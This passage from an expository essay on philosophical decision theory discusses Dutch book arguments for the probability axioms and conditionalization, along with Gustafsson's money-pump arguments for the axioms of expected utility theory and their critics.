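The total is the same negative number in every row. If r is less than p + q, the bookmaker reverses each transaction and she loses p + q − r.

### The converse

The theorem alone is no reason to obey the axioms, because it doesn't rule out that people who obey them are just as exposed to a sure loss. Hájek compares this to observing that everyone who breaks some rule will eventually die, which is no reason to keep the rule if everyone who keeps it will die too. In 1955, Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no set of bets can guarantee a loss to someone whose prices obey the axioms. In *Fair Bets and Inductive Probabilities*, Kemeny wanted to justify the axioms because critics complained that the philosopher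 Rudolf Carnap had assumed them without justification in developing his theory of how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis.

An example shows why the converse is true. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. The bookmaker sells her *a* contracts on rain and *b* contracts on no rain, where a negative number means that he buys them from her. If it rains, she makes $0.40 on each rain contract and loses $0.40 on each no-rain contract, for a total of 0.4(a − b). If it stays dry, she loses $0.60 on each rain contract and makes $0.60 on each no-rain contract, for a total of −0.6(a − b). These totals have opposite signs unless both are zero, so the bookmaker can choose *a* and *b* to make her lose in either case, but not in both.

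The general proof uses expected value. A contract on A, bought for P(A), gains 1 − P(A) if A is true and loses P(A) if it is not, so its expected value is

P(A) × (1 − P(A)) − (1 − P(A)) × P(A) = 0.

Selling at the same price also has an expected value of zero. When the credences are probabilities, the expected value of several bets is the sum of their separate expected values, so a package of fair bets has an expected value of zero. This expected value is the average of the agent's gains and losses across the possible states of the world, weighted by her probabilities for those states. If she lost money in every state, the average would be negative, so no package of fair bets can lose in every state.

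The argument requires one set of nonnegative weights on the states that add up to 1, with the price of each contract equal to the total weight of the states in which it pays. Credences that obey the axioms supply such weights, but credences of 0.6 and 0.6 do not, because they add up to 1.2. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* therefore combines the theorem and its converse into the statement that degrees of belief are consistent if and only if they are the values of a probability function.

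The converse holds only with some restrictions on what counts as a bet and as a sure loss. Someone who is 90% confident that water is H₂O will sell a $1 contract on it for $0.90, and on a common philosophical view she loses money in every possible world. But that degree of confidence was sensible before chemists had worked out what water is made of. So a loss should count as sure only if it follows by logic alone.

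Kemeny and Lehman also allowed only finitely many bets. Someone might think that all the tickets are equally likely to win in a lottery with one ticket for every positive integer. Her credence in each ticket must be 0, since equal positive credences would add up to more than 1 over enough tickets. She is therefore willing to give away a contract on every ticket, and she will have to pay $1 on the winning one. Ruling this out would require extending additivity to infinitely many propositions. Ernest Adams proved the corresponding Dutch book theorem in 1962, but de Finetti and Savage denied that rationality requires the extended axiom. Nobody could place and settle infinitely many bets, so the loss is purely theoretical, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes.

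### From prices to credences

Critics of the argument generally accept the mathematics. They question what else it takes to get from a theorem about prices to a conclusion about what people ought to believe, and Hájek separates out the extra premises. In slightly simplified form, they are:

- A person's credences match her betting prices.
- If she finds each of several bets fair, she finds them fair as a package.
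- If her prices expose her to a sure loss, she is irrational.

De Finetti defined credences in terms of betting prices, so the two must match. If a credence is instead a state of mind that helps to explain what someone would pay, her prices may not match her credences. She may enjoy betting or disapprove of it. She may also have views about a proposition that nobody will ever be able to check, but put no value on a contract that depends on it, because the contract will never be settled.

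Mathematical conjectures are a harder case. Suppose someone has to post a price for a bet that pays $1 if a conjecture is true. The conjecture is either provable or refutable, and she has no idea which. One half seems a sensible degree of confidence. But any price strictly between $0 and $1 exposes her to a sure loss, because the truth of the conjecture does not depend on how the world turns out. She might do better to post $0 or $1, which at least has a chance of being correct, even though she has no grounds for being certain either way. The price that best protects her against a bookmaker therefore differs from the degree of confidence her evidence supports.

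The standard reply is that the axioms describe an ideal agent who knows every logical truth. This removes the counterexample but also weakens the charge against ordinary people, who cannot be expected to know the answer to every mathematical question and may be managing their limited knowledge well.

### Refusing to bet, and winning

An agent who turns bookmakers down, or never meets a capable one, loses nothing. Hájek points out that you can die a painful death in Venice only if you go there, but that this is hardly a reason to stay away. How much a risk should matter depends on how likely it is, and the probability axioms don't determine how likely an agent is to meet an unscrupulous bookmaker.

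Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter tried to rule out this escape in 1976 with cases of forced betting, in which the agent has to post prices and an opponent chooses the stakes and which side of each bet she takes. They argued that if it is irrational to break the axioms there, it is irrational everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that forcing someone to bet does not guarantee a loss, because the opponent might choose the side on which she wins. If we add that he is competent and wants her money, she should post prices that obey the axioms, but her reason for doing so comes from the rules of that game and does not apply to someone outside it.

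The possibility of winning also leads to a more troubling objection, which Hájek raised in 2005. Reversing every bet in a Dutch book turns the sure loss into a sure gain. If the agent whose credences in rain and no rain were both 0.6 sells the two contracts instead of buying them, she collects $1.20 and pays out $1, gaining $0.20 whatever the weather. In general, if someone's prices break the axioms, there is a set of bets at those prices on which she is certain to win. The converse is also true, because if her prices obey the axioms, any set of bets at those prices has an expected value of zero and so cannot win in every state. If exposure to sure losses is a reason to obey the axioms, access to sure gains should be an equally good reason to break them. Hájek calls this the "Czech book" argument.

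He repairs the argument by having the agent accept bets she considers favourable as well as those she considers fair, since anyone who thinks $0.60 is a fair price for a contract would also buy it for $0.40. Someone with credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain can then buy both contracts for $0.40 each, spending $0.80 to collect $1. Her credences satisfy the probability axioms, and she too can have a sure gain. But she cannot suffer a sure loss, because bets whose expected values are all zero or more cannot add up to a loss in every state.

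| Bets the agent accepts | Her credences | Is a sure loss possible? | Is a sure gain possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair only | Break the axioms | Yes | Yes |
| Fair only | Obey the axioms | No | No |
| Fair or favourable | Break the axioms | Yes | Yes |
| Fair or favourable | Obey the axioms | No | Yes |

With the wider class of bets, breaking the axioms exposes the agent to a possible sure loss and gives her no kind of sure gain that she would otherwise lack. This restores the asymmetry the argument needs, but it does not help with the agent who refuses to bet or whose neighbours are all generous. A sure loss is also not always the worst option. As Hájek notes, losing a penny for certain is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

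### The package principle

The proof for additivity uses three contracts, which the agent judged separately. To conclude that she would accept all three together, we need what Hájek calls the package principle, that the value of a collection of bets is the sum of the values of the bets in it.

People often have good reason to violate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might happily stake $2 on a chance of winning enough to buy a magazine for the ride, and he may like two such bets equally well. He would be foolish to take both, because he could end up walking home. The trouble is with the prizes, since his last $2 are worth more to him than the other $2.

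Placing one bet can also change how confident the bettor is of winning another. In one of Hájek's examples, he is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics. Betting on Labour makes him less confident about her mood, so he should not simply add the values of a bet on Labour and a bet on her mood. Excluding such cases from the theorem would not help, because someone might break the axioms *only* in their credences about propositions of this sort, and the theorem would then not apply to them.

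Skyrms replies that these examples confuse two ways of combining bets. The physical aggregate of two bets is the goods you get from holding both at once. Their mathematical aggregate is a single bet whose utility in each possible state is the sum of the utilities that the two bets would pay there. The two aggregates differ for the man at the bus stop. Skyrms compares this to adding a quart of water to a quart of alcohol, which makes less than two quarts of liquid, though nobody thinks this refutes arithmetic. The proof of additivity requires only the mathematical aggregate. A bet that yields one unit of utility if either Stewball or Molly wins can be described as one bet on "Stewball or Molly", or as the mathematical aggregate of a bet on each. An agent who values it differently under the two descriptions cannot justify this by appealing to bus fares. She cannot appeal to a spouse's annoyance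 either, because a bet in Skyrms's sense is just a list of payoffs and does not include the act of placing it.

This seems a good answer to the examples, but it makes the argument less independent than it looked. We now need bets with stakes in utility, and we usually measure utility with a representation theorem like Ramsey's, whose axioms already lead to probabilistic credences. Hájek worries that the Dutch book then becomes superfluous. Skyrms accepts the connection but concludes that anyone who rejects the Dutch book argument must also be prepared to question utility theory. Some critics are prepared to question it, as the disputes over Allais's choices showed.

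John Norton suspects that the Dutch book argument is circular. His chapter *Not Bayes* identifies assumptions of the argument that already have the probability axioms built into them, and recounts failed attempts to remove the circularity. The package principle is an obvious candidate for such an assumption. We read credences off the values of contracts, so if we assume that those values add up, it is not surprising that credences do too.

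### One thing at two prices

Even if all of this can be settled, and breaking the axioms does cost people money, it doesn't follow that there is anything wrong with their *beliefs*. David Christensen made this point in 1991 by imagining a Bayesian Thought Police who torture anyone whose credences violate the axioms. Citizens would have an excellent reason to obey, but that reason would have nothing to do with whether their credences were reasonable.

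Skyrms and Brad Armendt answer that the argument does not depend on the loss. They build on Ramsey's remark about choices that depend on how the options are described. The racetrack bookmaker will pay four ounces for a single contract on either horse winning but two ounces for a pair of separate contracts, one on each horse. The two arrangements pay the same however the race ends, so he is putting two prices on the same thing. For Skyrms, the cunning bettor who exploits this is a "dramatic device", and the possibility of a Dutch book is a symptom of a deeper inconsistency. Armendt calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency". It exists whether or not anyone bets, so the objections about refusing bets or ending up on the winning side no longer apply.

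Not every violation fits the diagnosis. Susan Vineberg gives the example of a person who is less than fully confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because she has not heard that it was proved. She violates the axiom about logical truths, but she has put only one price on one contract. It seems more accurate to call this ignorance of mathematics than a divided mind. The theorem is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 4", to which she gives credence 1, so she could be said to value one thing in two ways, but she doesn't know that they are equivalent. The diagnosis fits violations of additivity better, although anyone who rejects the package principle will deny that two contracts are the same thing as one joint contract.

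Another doubt is that valuing a contract is a matter of preference as well as belief. If someone is more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow, she has made a mistake, and Christensen finds it implausible that the mistake is fundamentally in her *preferences*. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), he tried to keep the theorem and drop its practical side. He proposed that credences "sanction" certain bets as fair, meaning that they justify judging the bets fair, whether or not the person does so or would act on that judgment. Credences that break the axioms sanction bets that are logically guaranteed to lose money and so cannot be fair. To avoid the bus-fare problem, he later restricted this step to "simple agents", who care only about money and value each dollar equally. He then argued that if such credences are defective in a simple agent, they are defective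 in anyone. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach defended a similar argument, in which a person's degrees of belief are the betting odds she considers fair.

The philosopher Patrick Maher rejects these later versions. He argued in 1997 that Howson and Urbach cannot explain what makes odds fair without appealing to preference and utility, which they had hoped to avoid. He also thinks that the versions without practical consequences tend to beg the question against the most interesting opponents of the view that credences must be probabilities. For example, someone who has heard of neither player in a tennis match might give credence 0.3 to each of them winning and leave the rest uncommitted. She will pay $0.30 for a contract on either player but would want at least $0.70 to sell one, and at those prices there is no Dutch book against her. Constructing one requires the assumption that a credence of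 0.3 makes $0.30 a fair price for selling as well as for buying, which she denies. Maher's own argument for probabilities is open to the same charge, since his opponents need not accept its axioms about preference either.

Christensen revised his argument in 2004, and Maher criticised the revision two years later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a gap in the step from simple agents to everyone else. A simple agent's defect lies in the combination of her credences and a certain way of valuing money, so the same credences might be harmless in someone who values things differently. The entry does accept a conditional version of Skyrms and Armendt's conclusion. If an agent uses her credences to evaluate options by the usual rule of expected value, then credences that break the axioms make those evaluations self-defeating, and we can see this without knowing anything about the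 world or her tastes. But no one has shown that every rational believer must use her credences that way.

### Changing one's mind

All the bets so far take place at one time. The axioms permit someone to be 90% confident of rain at noon and 10% confident at one o'clock, having learned nothing in between. Most people who model beliefs as probabilities, known as Bayesians, add a rule for change called conditionalization. It requires that when you learn E, and nothing stronger, your new credence in any proposition X should be your old credence in X given E, which is your old credence in "X and E" divided by your old credence in E:

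P_new(X) = P_old(X given E) = P_old(X and E) / P_old(E).

De Finetti had a Dutch book argument for the division on the right, using conditional bets that are refunded if E is false. But his argument concerns credences held at a single time. In 1967, Ian Hacking argued that no Dutch book argument could support the rule for changing credences. Skyrms credits David Lewis with finding one, which Paul Teller reported in 1973.

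This example applies figures from the Stanford Encyclopedia's supplement on Bayesian epistemology to the weather. A woman has credence 1/5 that her barometer will fall overnight, 1/5 that it will rain tomorrow, and 1/10 that both will happen. Her credence in rain given a fall is therefore 1/10 divided by 1/5, or 1/2. But she plans to raise her credence in rain to 0.6 if she sees the barometer fall. Before she looks, a bookmaker sells her a bet for $0.02 that pays $0.10 if the barometer falls. He also pays her $0.50 for a $1 contract on rain, which is cancelled and refunded if the barometer does not fall. Both prices are fair by her present credences. If the barometer falls, he then sells her a $1 contract on rain for $0.60, which is fair by her new credence.

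| | Bet on the barometer | Rain contract sold for $0.50 | Rain contract bought for $0.60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fall | −$0.02 | Refunded | Not offered | −$0.02 |
| Fall, then rain | +$0.08 | −$0.50 | +$0.40 | −$0.02 |
| Fall, no rain | +$0.08 | +$0.50 | −$0.60 | −$0.02 |

If the barometer falls, she buys for $0.60 what she has just sold for $0.50, and loses $0.10. The small bet on the barometer spreads that loss so that she loses the same amount whether or not it falls. In general, that amount is the difference between her planned credence and her conditional credence, multiplied by her credence in the evidence, which here is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If she planned to raise her credence to only 0.4, the bookmaker would reverse the bets. Skyrms explains the fault as another case of setting two prices for the same bet. She can bet on rain given a fall by taking the conditional contract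 now, or by setting the money aside and betting once she has seen the barometer, and her plan prices these differently. In 1987 he proved the converse, that someone who plans to conditionalize, and whose credences otherwise obey the axioms, is immune to books of this kind. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, notes that these theorems depend on substantial assumptions about what evidence the agent might receive.

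Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the argument supports less than it seems to. The bookmaker has to choose his opening bets before the barometer moves, so he needs to know whether the woman's degree of belief will end up above or below 1/2. If she has no plan and waits to see how she feels, he has no strategy that guarantees a profit. Hájek replies that the bookmaker might still choose the right bets by luck, but he might equally choose the wrong ones and hand her a sure gain. The argument shows at most that one should not commit oneself in advance to a rule other than conditionalization, not that everyone must conditionalize.

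Evidence can also change your credences without making you certain of any proposition. In Richard Jeffrey's example, you see a piece of cloth by candlelight. Suppose its look leaves you 70% confident that it is green and 30% confident that it is blue. Jeffrey's more general rule keeps your credences conditional on each colour fixed and weights them by your new credences in the colours. If you thought the cloth 40% likely to sell if green and 80% likely if blue, your new credence that it will sell is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52. Armendt constructed a Dutch book against people who plan to depart from this rule too.

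A more serious problem is that bets spread over time can also guarantee a loss for people who are plainly reasonable. Christensen describes someone who has just taken a drug that will make him believe, in an hour, that he can fly. Suppose he knows that his credence will then be 0.99. He now thinks the idea absurd, so he will sell for a penny a contract that pays $1 if he can fly. In an hour he will buy it back for $0.99, for a certain loss of $0.98. He could avoid this by adopting his future credence now, as van Fraassen's "Reflection" principle requires, but then he would already believe that he can fly. Christensen concludes that disagreement between a person's earlier and later selves need be no more irrational than disagreement between a husband and wife, whom a bookmaker could also exploit as a couple. This reply also weakens Lewis's argument, which relies on bets made at two different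 times too. Rachael Briggs tries to separate the cases by saying that the book against the man who took the drug reveals justified doubt about his future self, whereas the book against the woman with the barometer reveals an inconsistency.

The woman may be able to avoid the book by looking ahead. She knows her own plan, so before the barometer moves she can work out that taking the opening bets will lead to a loss of $0.02, and turn them down. Maher developed this objection in 1992, following Isaac Levi, by analysing the bets as a sequence of choices. Skyrms answered in *Discussion* (1993, reprinted in 2016) that the original arguments contain no formal mistake, and he described how the bookmaker could ensure that she loses even if she looks ahead. Maher replied that accepting a sure loss is not always irrational, because every alternative may be worse. On his view, choosing an act is irrational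 when another available act would have been better whatever happened.

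## Money pumps: the case that preferences must obey the axioms

Foresight is a natural defence against being exploited through trades, as it is with bets, and much of the debate about money pumps is about whether it works. A money-pump argument describes a possible situation in which someone who violates an axiom, but is otherwise rational, pays for something he could have kept for free, even though he knew from the start which offers he would receive. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to support every axiom of expected utility theory this way. He believes he succeeds for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he claims only something close to a money pump.

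### The professor with three contracts

The first example comes from *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955). A Mr. S. can become a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the full professorship to the associate one because the title matters more to him than $500, and he prefers the associate professorship to the assistant one for the same reason. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. The head of department lets him have the associate post instead of the assistant one for $25, and then the full professorship for another $25. The head then offers to arrange the assistant professorship too, since Mr. S. prefers it to the full one.

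The story breaks off there. In Gustafsson's retelling, the professor already holds the contract for the full professorship. He pays $20 for each of three trades, which leaves him with the same contract and $60 less. Davidson and his co-authors credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. The term "money pump" dates from a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

Davidson and colleagues' main argument in 1955 was that a rational choice selects an option to which no other is preferred, and Mr. S. has no such option, because whichever job he picks, he prefers another. This argument doesn't need the bribes or any trades, but it assumes that his preferences between pairs of jobs still hold when all three are available. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, asks what justifies that assumption. An argument from a series of trades seems to assume less, since Mr. S.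 compares only two contracts in each trade.

Circular preferences can also arise for respectable reasons. Suppose that a third of the voters rank three policies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the voters then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A committed democrat who prefers whatever the majority prefers will have circular preferences, although none of the voters do.

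### How foresight blocks the pump

The pump needs only one payment. Let A be the full professorship, B the associate one and C the assistant one. Mr. S.'s preferences are then A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Let A− be the full professorship minus a $20 bribe. He still prefers A− to B, and he prefers C to A−. He starts with A, and the head offers to trade it for C, then C for B, and then B for A−. If Mr. S. considers each offer as if it were the only one, he accepts all three and has paid $20 for the contract he started with.

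If he did not know what was coming, his loss would prove little, because anyone can lose money to someone better informed. But if he knows about all the offers, he can use backward induction, which means predicting his later choices and using the predictions to decide now. He starts with the last offer:

- At the third offer, he would choose between A− and B. He prefers A−, so he would accept.
- At the second offer, accepting would give him B, which he would then trade for A−. Refusing would leave him with C. He prefers C to A−, so he would refuse.
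- At the first offer, accepting would leave him with C, because he would refuse the next trade. Refusing would leave him with A. He prefers C, so he accepts.

He trades once, becomes an assistant professor and pays nothing. His preferences are as circular as before, but this set-up no longer exploits them.

In 2000, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described a pump that works even if Mr. S. looks ahead. It again has three rounds, but the head now repeats any offer that Mr. S. refuses. Mr. S. would accept whichever trade was on offer in the last round. If he has accepted the first trade and holds C, accepting the second leads to A− and refusing it leads to B, so he would accept and end up with A−. If he has refused the first trade and still holds A, accepting the repeated offer leads to B and refusing it leads to C, so he would accept and end up with B. In the first round, he is therefore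 choosing between A− and B. He prefers A−, so he makes all three trades and pays.

This reasoning assumes that even after making a mistake, Mr. S. would go on choosing rationally and trusting himself to do so. He might reasonably doubt that. Suppose he expects that if he accepted the first trade, he would choose badly afterwards and end up with C. He would then refuse the trade and end up with B, which he prefers to C. Accepting it would indeed have been a mistake, and because he refuses, he never finds out whether he would have chosen badly afterwards.

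### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed this weakness by reversing the order of the offers. Mr. S. again starts with A. The head first offers him A− for A, which amounts to asking him to pay $20 for nothing. If he refuses, the head offers B for A, and if he refuses again, C for A. The series ends if he accepts any offer. Backward induction starts from the third offer, in the top row.

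| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: C for A | C | A | Accept |
| Second: B for A | B | C, by accepting the third offer | Accept |
| First: A− for A | A− | B, by accepting the second offer | Accept |

Mr. S. hands over $20 at once and keeps the contract he could have kept for free.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such a problem "BI-terminating", because at every stage the choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. Their argument therefore requires only that Mr. S. stays rational, and expects to, for as long as he has made no mistake. It assumes nothing about how he would behave after one. Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. Then he reaches the second offer without having made a mistake, and still trusts himself to choose rationally. If refusing the second offer were rational too, he would take C at the third. But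 he can foresee this at the second offer, and he prefers B to C, so refusing is not rational and he would take B. Knowing this at the first offer, he faces a choice between A− and B, and he prefers A−. Refusing the first offer is therefore not rational either.

If a preference is strong enough, the pump can be made longer. Suppose that Mr. S. would pay one cent more for the option he prefers, however much he was already paying. The last offer could then be C for one cent, the one before it B for two cents, the one before that A for three cents, and so on back to a first offer of A for $1,000,000.02. The same reasoning leads him to accept this first offer, so he never sees the other 100 million or so. Few people's preferences would be this robust. If he stopped caring about titles once they had cost him $10,000, he could lose only about that much.

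Paying seems sensible for Mr. S., because he knows that if he refuses, he will end up with B, which he likes less than A−. Maher made the same point about sure losses in betting. Gustafsson accepts it here but replies that he is criticizing the structure of Mr. S.'s preferences, not the payment. The only reason Mr. S. cannot count on keeping A is that his preferences would lead him to trade it away later. Brian Hedden has compared a person's successive selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who each choose sensibly but do worse than they could have done together. Gustafsson answers that those players want different things, whereas Mr. S. has the same preferences throughout. Mr. S. also differs in this respect from Christensen's man who had taken the drug.

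In 2017, Arif Ahmed proposed another escape, a rule to avoid any option that could lead, through permitted choices, to a result one would not choose from the full menu. Mr. S. would not choose A− with A, B and C all available, so the rule tells him to refuse the first offer. Gustafsson replies that the proof above still shows that refusing is irrational, and he constructs a more elaborate pump, using gambles, that works against someone who follows the rule. Ahmed answers the first point by saying that people who follow his rule may be irrational but still keep their money in the Upfront Money Pump. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant to whether circular preferences are irrational, and he is right, but it is relevant to whether people with such preferences actually lose money.

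### From cycles to transitivity

The Upfront Money Pump can be extended to circles of any length, so it supports acyclicity, the condition that strict preferences never run in a circle. Transitivity is a stronger condition. Suppose a coffee drinker likes sugar and cares only about taste. She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, but she can taste the difference between one and three. She is therefore indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. This violates transitivity, because one lump is at least as good to her as two, and two at least as good as three, but one is not at least as good as three. The pump doesn't work on her because she has only one strict preference, which can't form a circle.

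Suppose someone is indifferent between neighbours in a series but prefers the first member to the last. Davidson and colleagues thought that swaps between neighbours would be enough to exploit her, because she would move step by step from the first member to the last. But since she is indifferent to each swap, she could equally well decline it, so an exploiter cannot rely on her to trade.

Adding small charges strengthens the argument by turning her indifferences into preferences. Suppose she would pay up to ten cents more for three lumps than for one, and we offer her a cup with one lump for free, two lumps for two cents, or three lumps for five cents. She prefers the free cup to the two-cent cup, which tastes the same to her and costs more. For the same reason, she prefers the two-cent cup to the five-cent cup. But she prefers the five-cent cup to the free one, because the better taste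 is worth ten cents to her. These strict preferences form a circle, so the pump applies.

This assumes that a small charge always breaks an indifference, which is a special case of transitivity. People who doubt transitivity often doubt this too. Someone indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston may still be indifferent if the trip to Boston costs $1. Gustafsson replies that this kind of indifference works like a preferential gap, so the pump he uses against gaps to defend completeness can also be used here. His reply therefore depends on whether that pump works.

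He had published another way to extend the argument in 2010. It uses gambles on three events, exactly one of which will happen:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Gamble 2 | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Gamble 3 | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

Gamble 1 gives the coffee drinker a better cup than gamble 2 does in event 1 and an equally good one in the other two events. In the same way, gamble 2 beats gamble 3, and gamble 3 beats gamble 1. If she prefers a gamble that is better in one event and at least as good in the others, her preferences among the three gambles form a circle.

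The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012) that this method works only if the agent gives each event a positive probability and has the same preferences whichever event occurs. His example is a climber choosing between Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633 metres) and Gran Paradiso (4,061 metres), who does not know how fit he will be next year. If he is very fit, he will find all three equally dull, and if he is unfit, he will find them equally horrendous. He will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only if he is moderately fit, and even then he will be indifferent between either of them and Monte Rosa. If we arrange the three climbs in the pattern of the table, with his fitness as the event, he has only one strict preference among the gambles, so his preferences do not form a circle. An exploiter could use a roulette wheel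 instead, but the climber would still be uncertain about his fitness whatever colour came up. Mongin concludes that the argument is valid but restricted in scope.

### A coin toss against independence

The money pump against violations of independence uses a chance event. In a case adapted from one of Gustafsson's to use a coin toss, a woman prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because she does not want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a 1/4 chance of $3 million to a 1/2 chance of $1 million, since she risks getting nothing either way. Independence forbids this combination of preferences, because the second pair of options only adds a coin toss before each option in the first. She gets the original option if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails.

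Suppose she holds a ticket that gives her an even chance of $3 million if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so her overall chance of winning is 1/4. Before the toss, an exploiter offers to leave her alone if she pays him $100. She knows that if she refuses and the coin lands heads, he will offer her $1 million for the ticket.

She reasons backward. After heads, she would take the $1 million, since she prefers it to an even chance of $3 million. Refusing to pay the $100 therefore gives her a 1/2 chance of $1 million. She prefers a 1/4 chance of $3 million, and we can suppose she still does when it costs her $100, so she pays.

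| Plan | Heads, and the ticket wins | Heads, and the ticket loses | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $100 at the start | $3 million − $100 | −$100 | −$100 |
| Refuse both offers | $3 million | $0 | $0 |
| Refuse to pay, then take $1 million after heads | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

She follows the first plan and so pays to protect herself from an offer she would like, although the second plan would leave her $100 better off whatever happened. Someone who satisfied independence and shared her preference for the certain million would also prefer a 1/2 chance of $1 million to a 1/4 chance of $3 million. That person would refuse to pay and would take the million if the coin landed heads.

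This pump only rules out a preference that reverses when we place the coin toss in front. The axiom also rules out a strict preference becoming indifference. Gustafsson uses a small charge to turn that indifference into a reversal, but this step relies on transitivity and on the assumption that someone who would rather not pay the charge would also rather not risk paying it. In his separate pump for Allais's choices, chance determines which of two trades the exploiter will offer.

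### Why continuity has only a near-pump

Under continuity, a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be outweighed. Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death for the second bar. Suppose she would also prefer two bars to one if the two cost her ten cents. She prefers one bar to any gamble between two bars and death, so she must also prefer two bars minus ten cents to any such gamble. If she faces a gamble that gives her two bars with a one-in-a-billion chance of death, she will pay ten cents to remove the risk, and she will pay the same if the chance is one in a trillion or smaller.

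This comes close to giving money away. By paying ten cents to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of death, she values her life at $100 million or more. At one in a trillion the figure is $100 billion, and it grows without limit as the risk shrinks. But she does not suffer a sure loss, because there is always some chance that the ten cents saved her life. The exploiter also takes on a tiny risk, because he has to give her two bars for certain in exchange for the gamble.

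No money pump can guarantee a loss for some agents who violate continuity but satisfy the other three axioms. One example is an agent who always picks the gamble with the smallest chance of the worst outcome, breaks ties by comparing the chances of the second-worst outcome, and so on. To argue that such preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs a new principle, that one should not pay a fixed amount to change an arbitrarily small chance. He admits that this may be less plausible than the principle that one should not pay for what one could have kept for free.

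An obvious answer is that death is infinitely worse than losing a candy bar. Gustafsson replies that someone who thinks this should pay any finite sum for any reduction in the risk of death, which seems fanatical, but he concedes that infinite differences may justify doing so. He therefore finds the argument compelling only for agents whose preferences contain no infinite differences. This is a serious limitation, since people usually reject continuity because they think some outcomes are infinitely better or worse than others.

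### What the pumps assume

Gustafsson's arguments have to come in a particular order, because most of them use axioms that he has defended earlier.

| Target | Other axioms assumed |
|---|---|
| Circles of strict preference | None |
| Transitivity | Completeness |
| A preference that reverses behind a coin toss | None |
| Independence | Completeness and transitivity |
| Continuity (near-pump) | Completeness, transitivity and independence |

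Preferences can violate an axiom by having a gap. For example, someone may prefer A to B and B to C but have no view about how A compares with C. This violates transitivity, but gives an exploiter no preference between A and C to use. Gustafsson rules out such cases by appealing to completeness, for which he has a separate pump. A critic who thinks gaps can be rational can therefore accept the pumps against circles and reversals without accepting all of expected utility theory.

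All of Gustafsson's arguments except the pump for completeness assume that any strict preference is worth some payment. Without this assumption, Mr. S. could avoid exploitation by never paying for anything. Gustafsson defends it by arguing that if you prefer one thing to another, you must prefer it by some margin. The payment can be in anything the agent cares about, not just money, and if the smallest coin is too large, the exploiter can ask for a small chance of receiving it.

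This is plausible for most preferences but not for all. Suppose Mr. S. cared about salary above all else and used titles only to break ties. He would strictly prefer the better title at equal pay, but he would not give up a cent for it, or accept any chance of losing a cent. An exploiter would have to find something he cared about even less than titles and ask for that instead.

Another premise is that preferences are irrational if they would force someone to act irrationally in some possible situation, however unlikely. Gustafsson defends this by saying that there is no such thing as rational luck, so whether Mr. S. is rational cannot depend on whether he ever meets a corrupt head of department. This answers the objection that few people meet exploiters, but it also limits what the argument can establish. Gustafsson says he does not aim to show that circular preferences are likely to have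 bad effects.

The premise that it is irrational to pay for what one could have kept for free also needs careful wording. Under a simpler premise, that it is irrational to end up with something worse than one could have had, even people with ordinary preferences would count as irrational. If someone is offered an endless series of extra dollars and can stop at any time, then wherever he stops, he could have had more. John Cantwell used the simpler premise in a 2002 set-up with four choice points. Whatever an agent with circular preferences does there, he ends up paying for something that was available for free. But this may not be the thing he started with, so he might even be better off than before, and no exploiter is sure to profit.

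Critics have used a version of this case against money pumps in general. If you accept all of the infinitely many offers, you have to return all the money and pay a fee. Since more money is always better, a perfectly rational person seemingly must accept each offer and end up paying. Gustafsson replies with a proof by contradiction. If rationality required you to accept every offer, you could predict at the first offer that accepting it would lead to a loss, and you would refuse. So rationality cannot require this. He only sketches an answer to when you should stop.

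### Sticking to a plan

Backward induction assumes that a choice depends only on the outcomes the agent can still reach. At the third offer in the Upfront Money Pump, Mr. S. compares A with C and ignores how he got there. He can remember every offer, as long as the memory gives him no reason to choose A over C. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* therefore goes too far in treating this as an assumption that agents have no memory.

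The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected the assumption in 1990 and proposed "resolute choice", in which a person adopts a plan and keeps to it, even when they would otherwise prefer to abandon it. A resolute Mr. S. plans to refuse all three offers, does so, and keeps the full professorship and his $20. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes McClennen's description of this as a "cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves", but questions whether people are psychologically capable of it.

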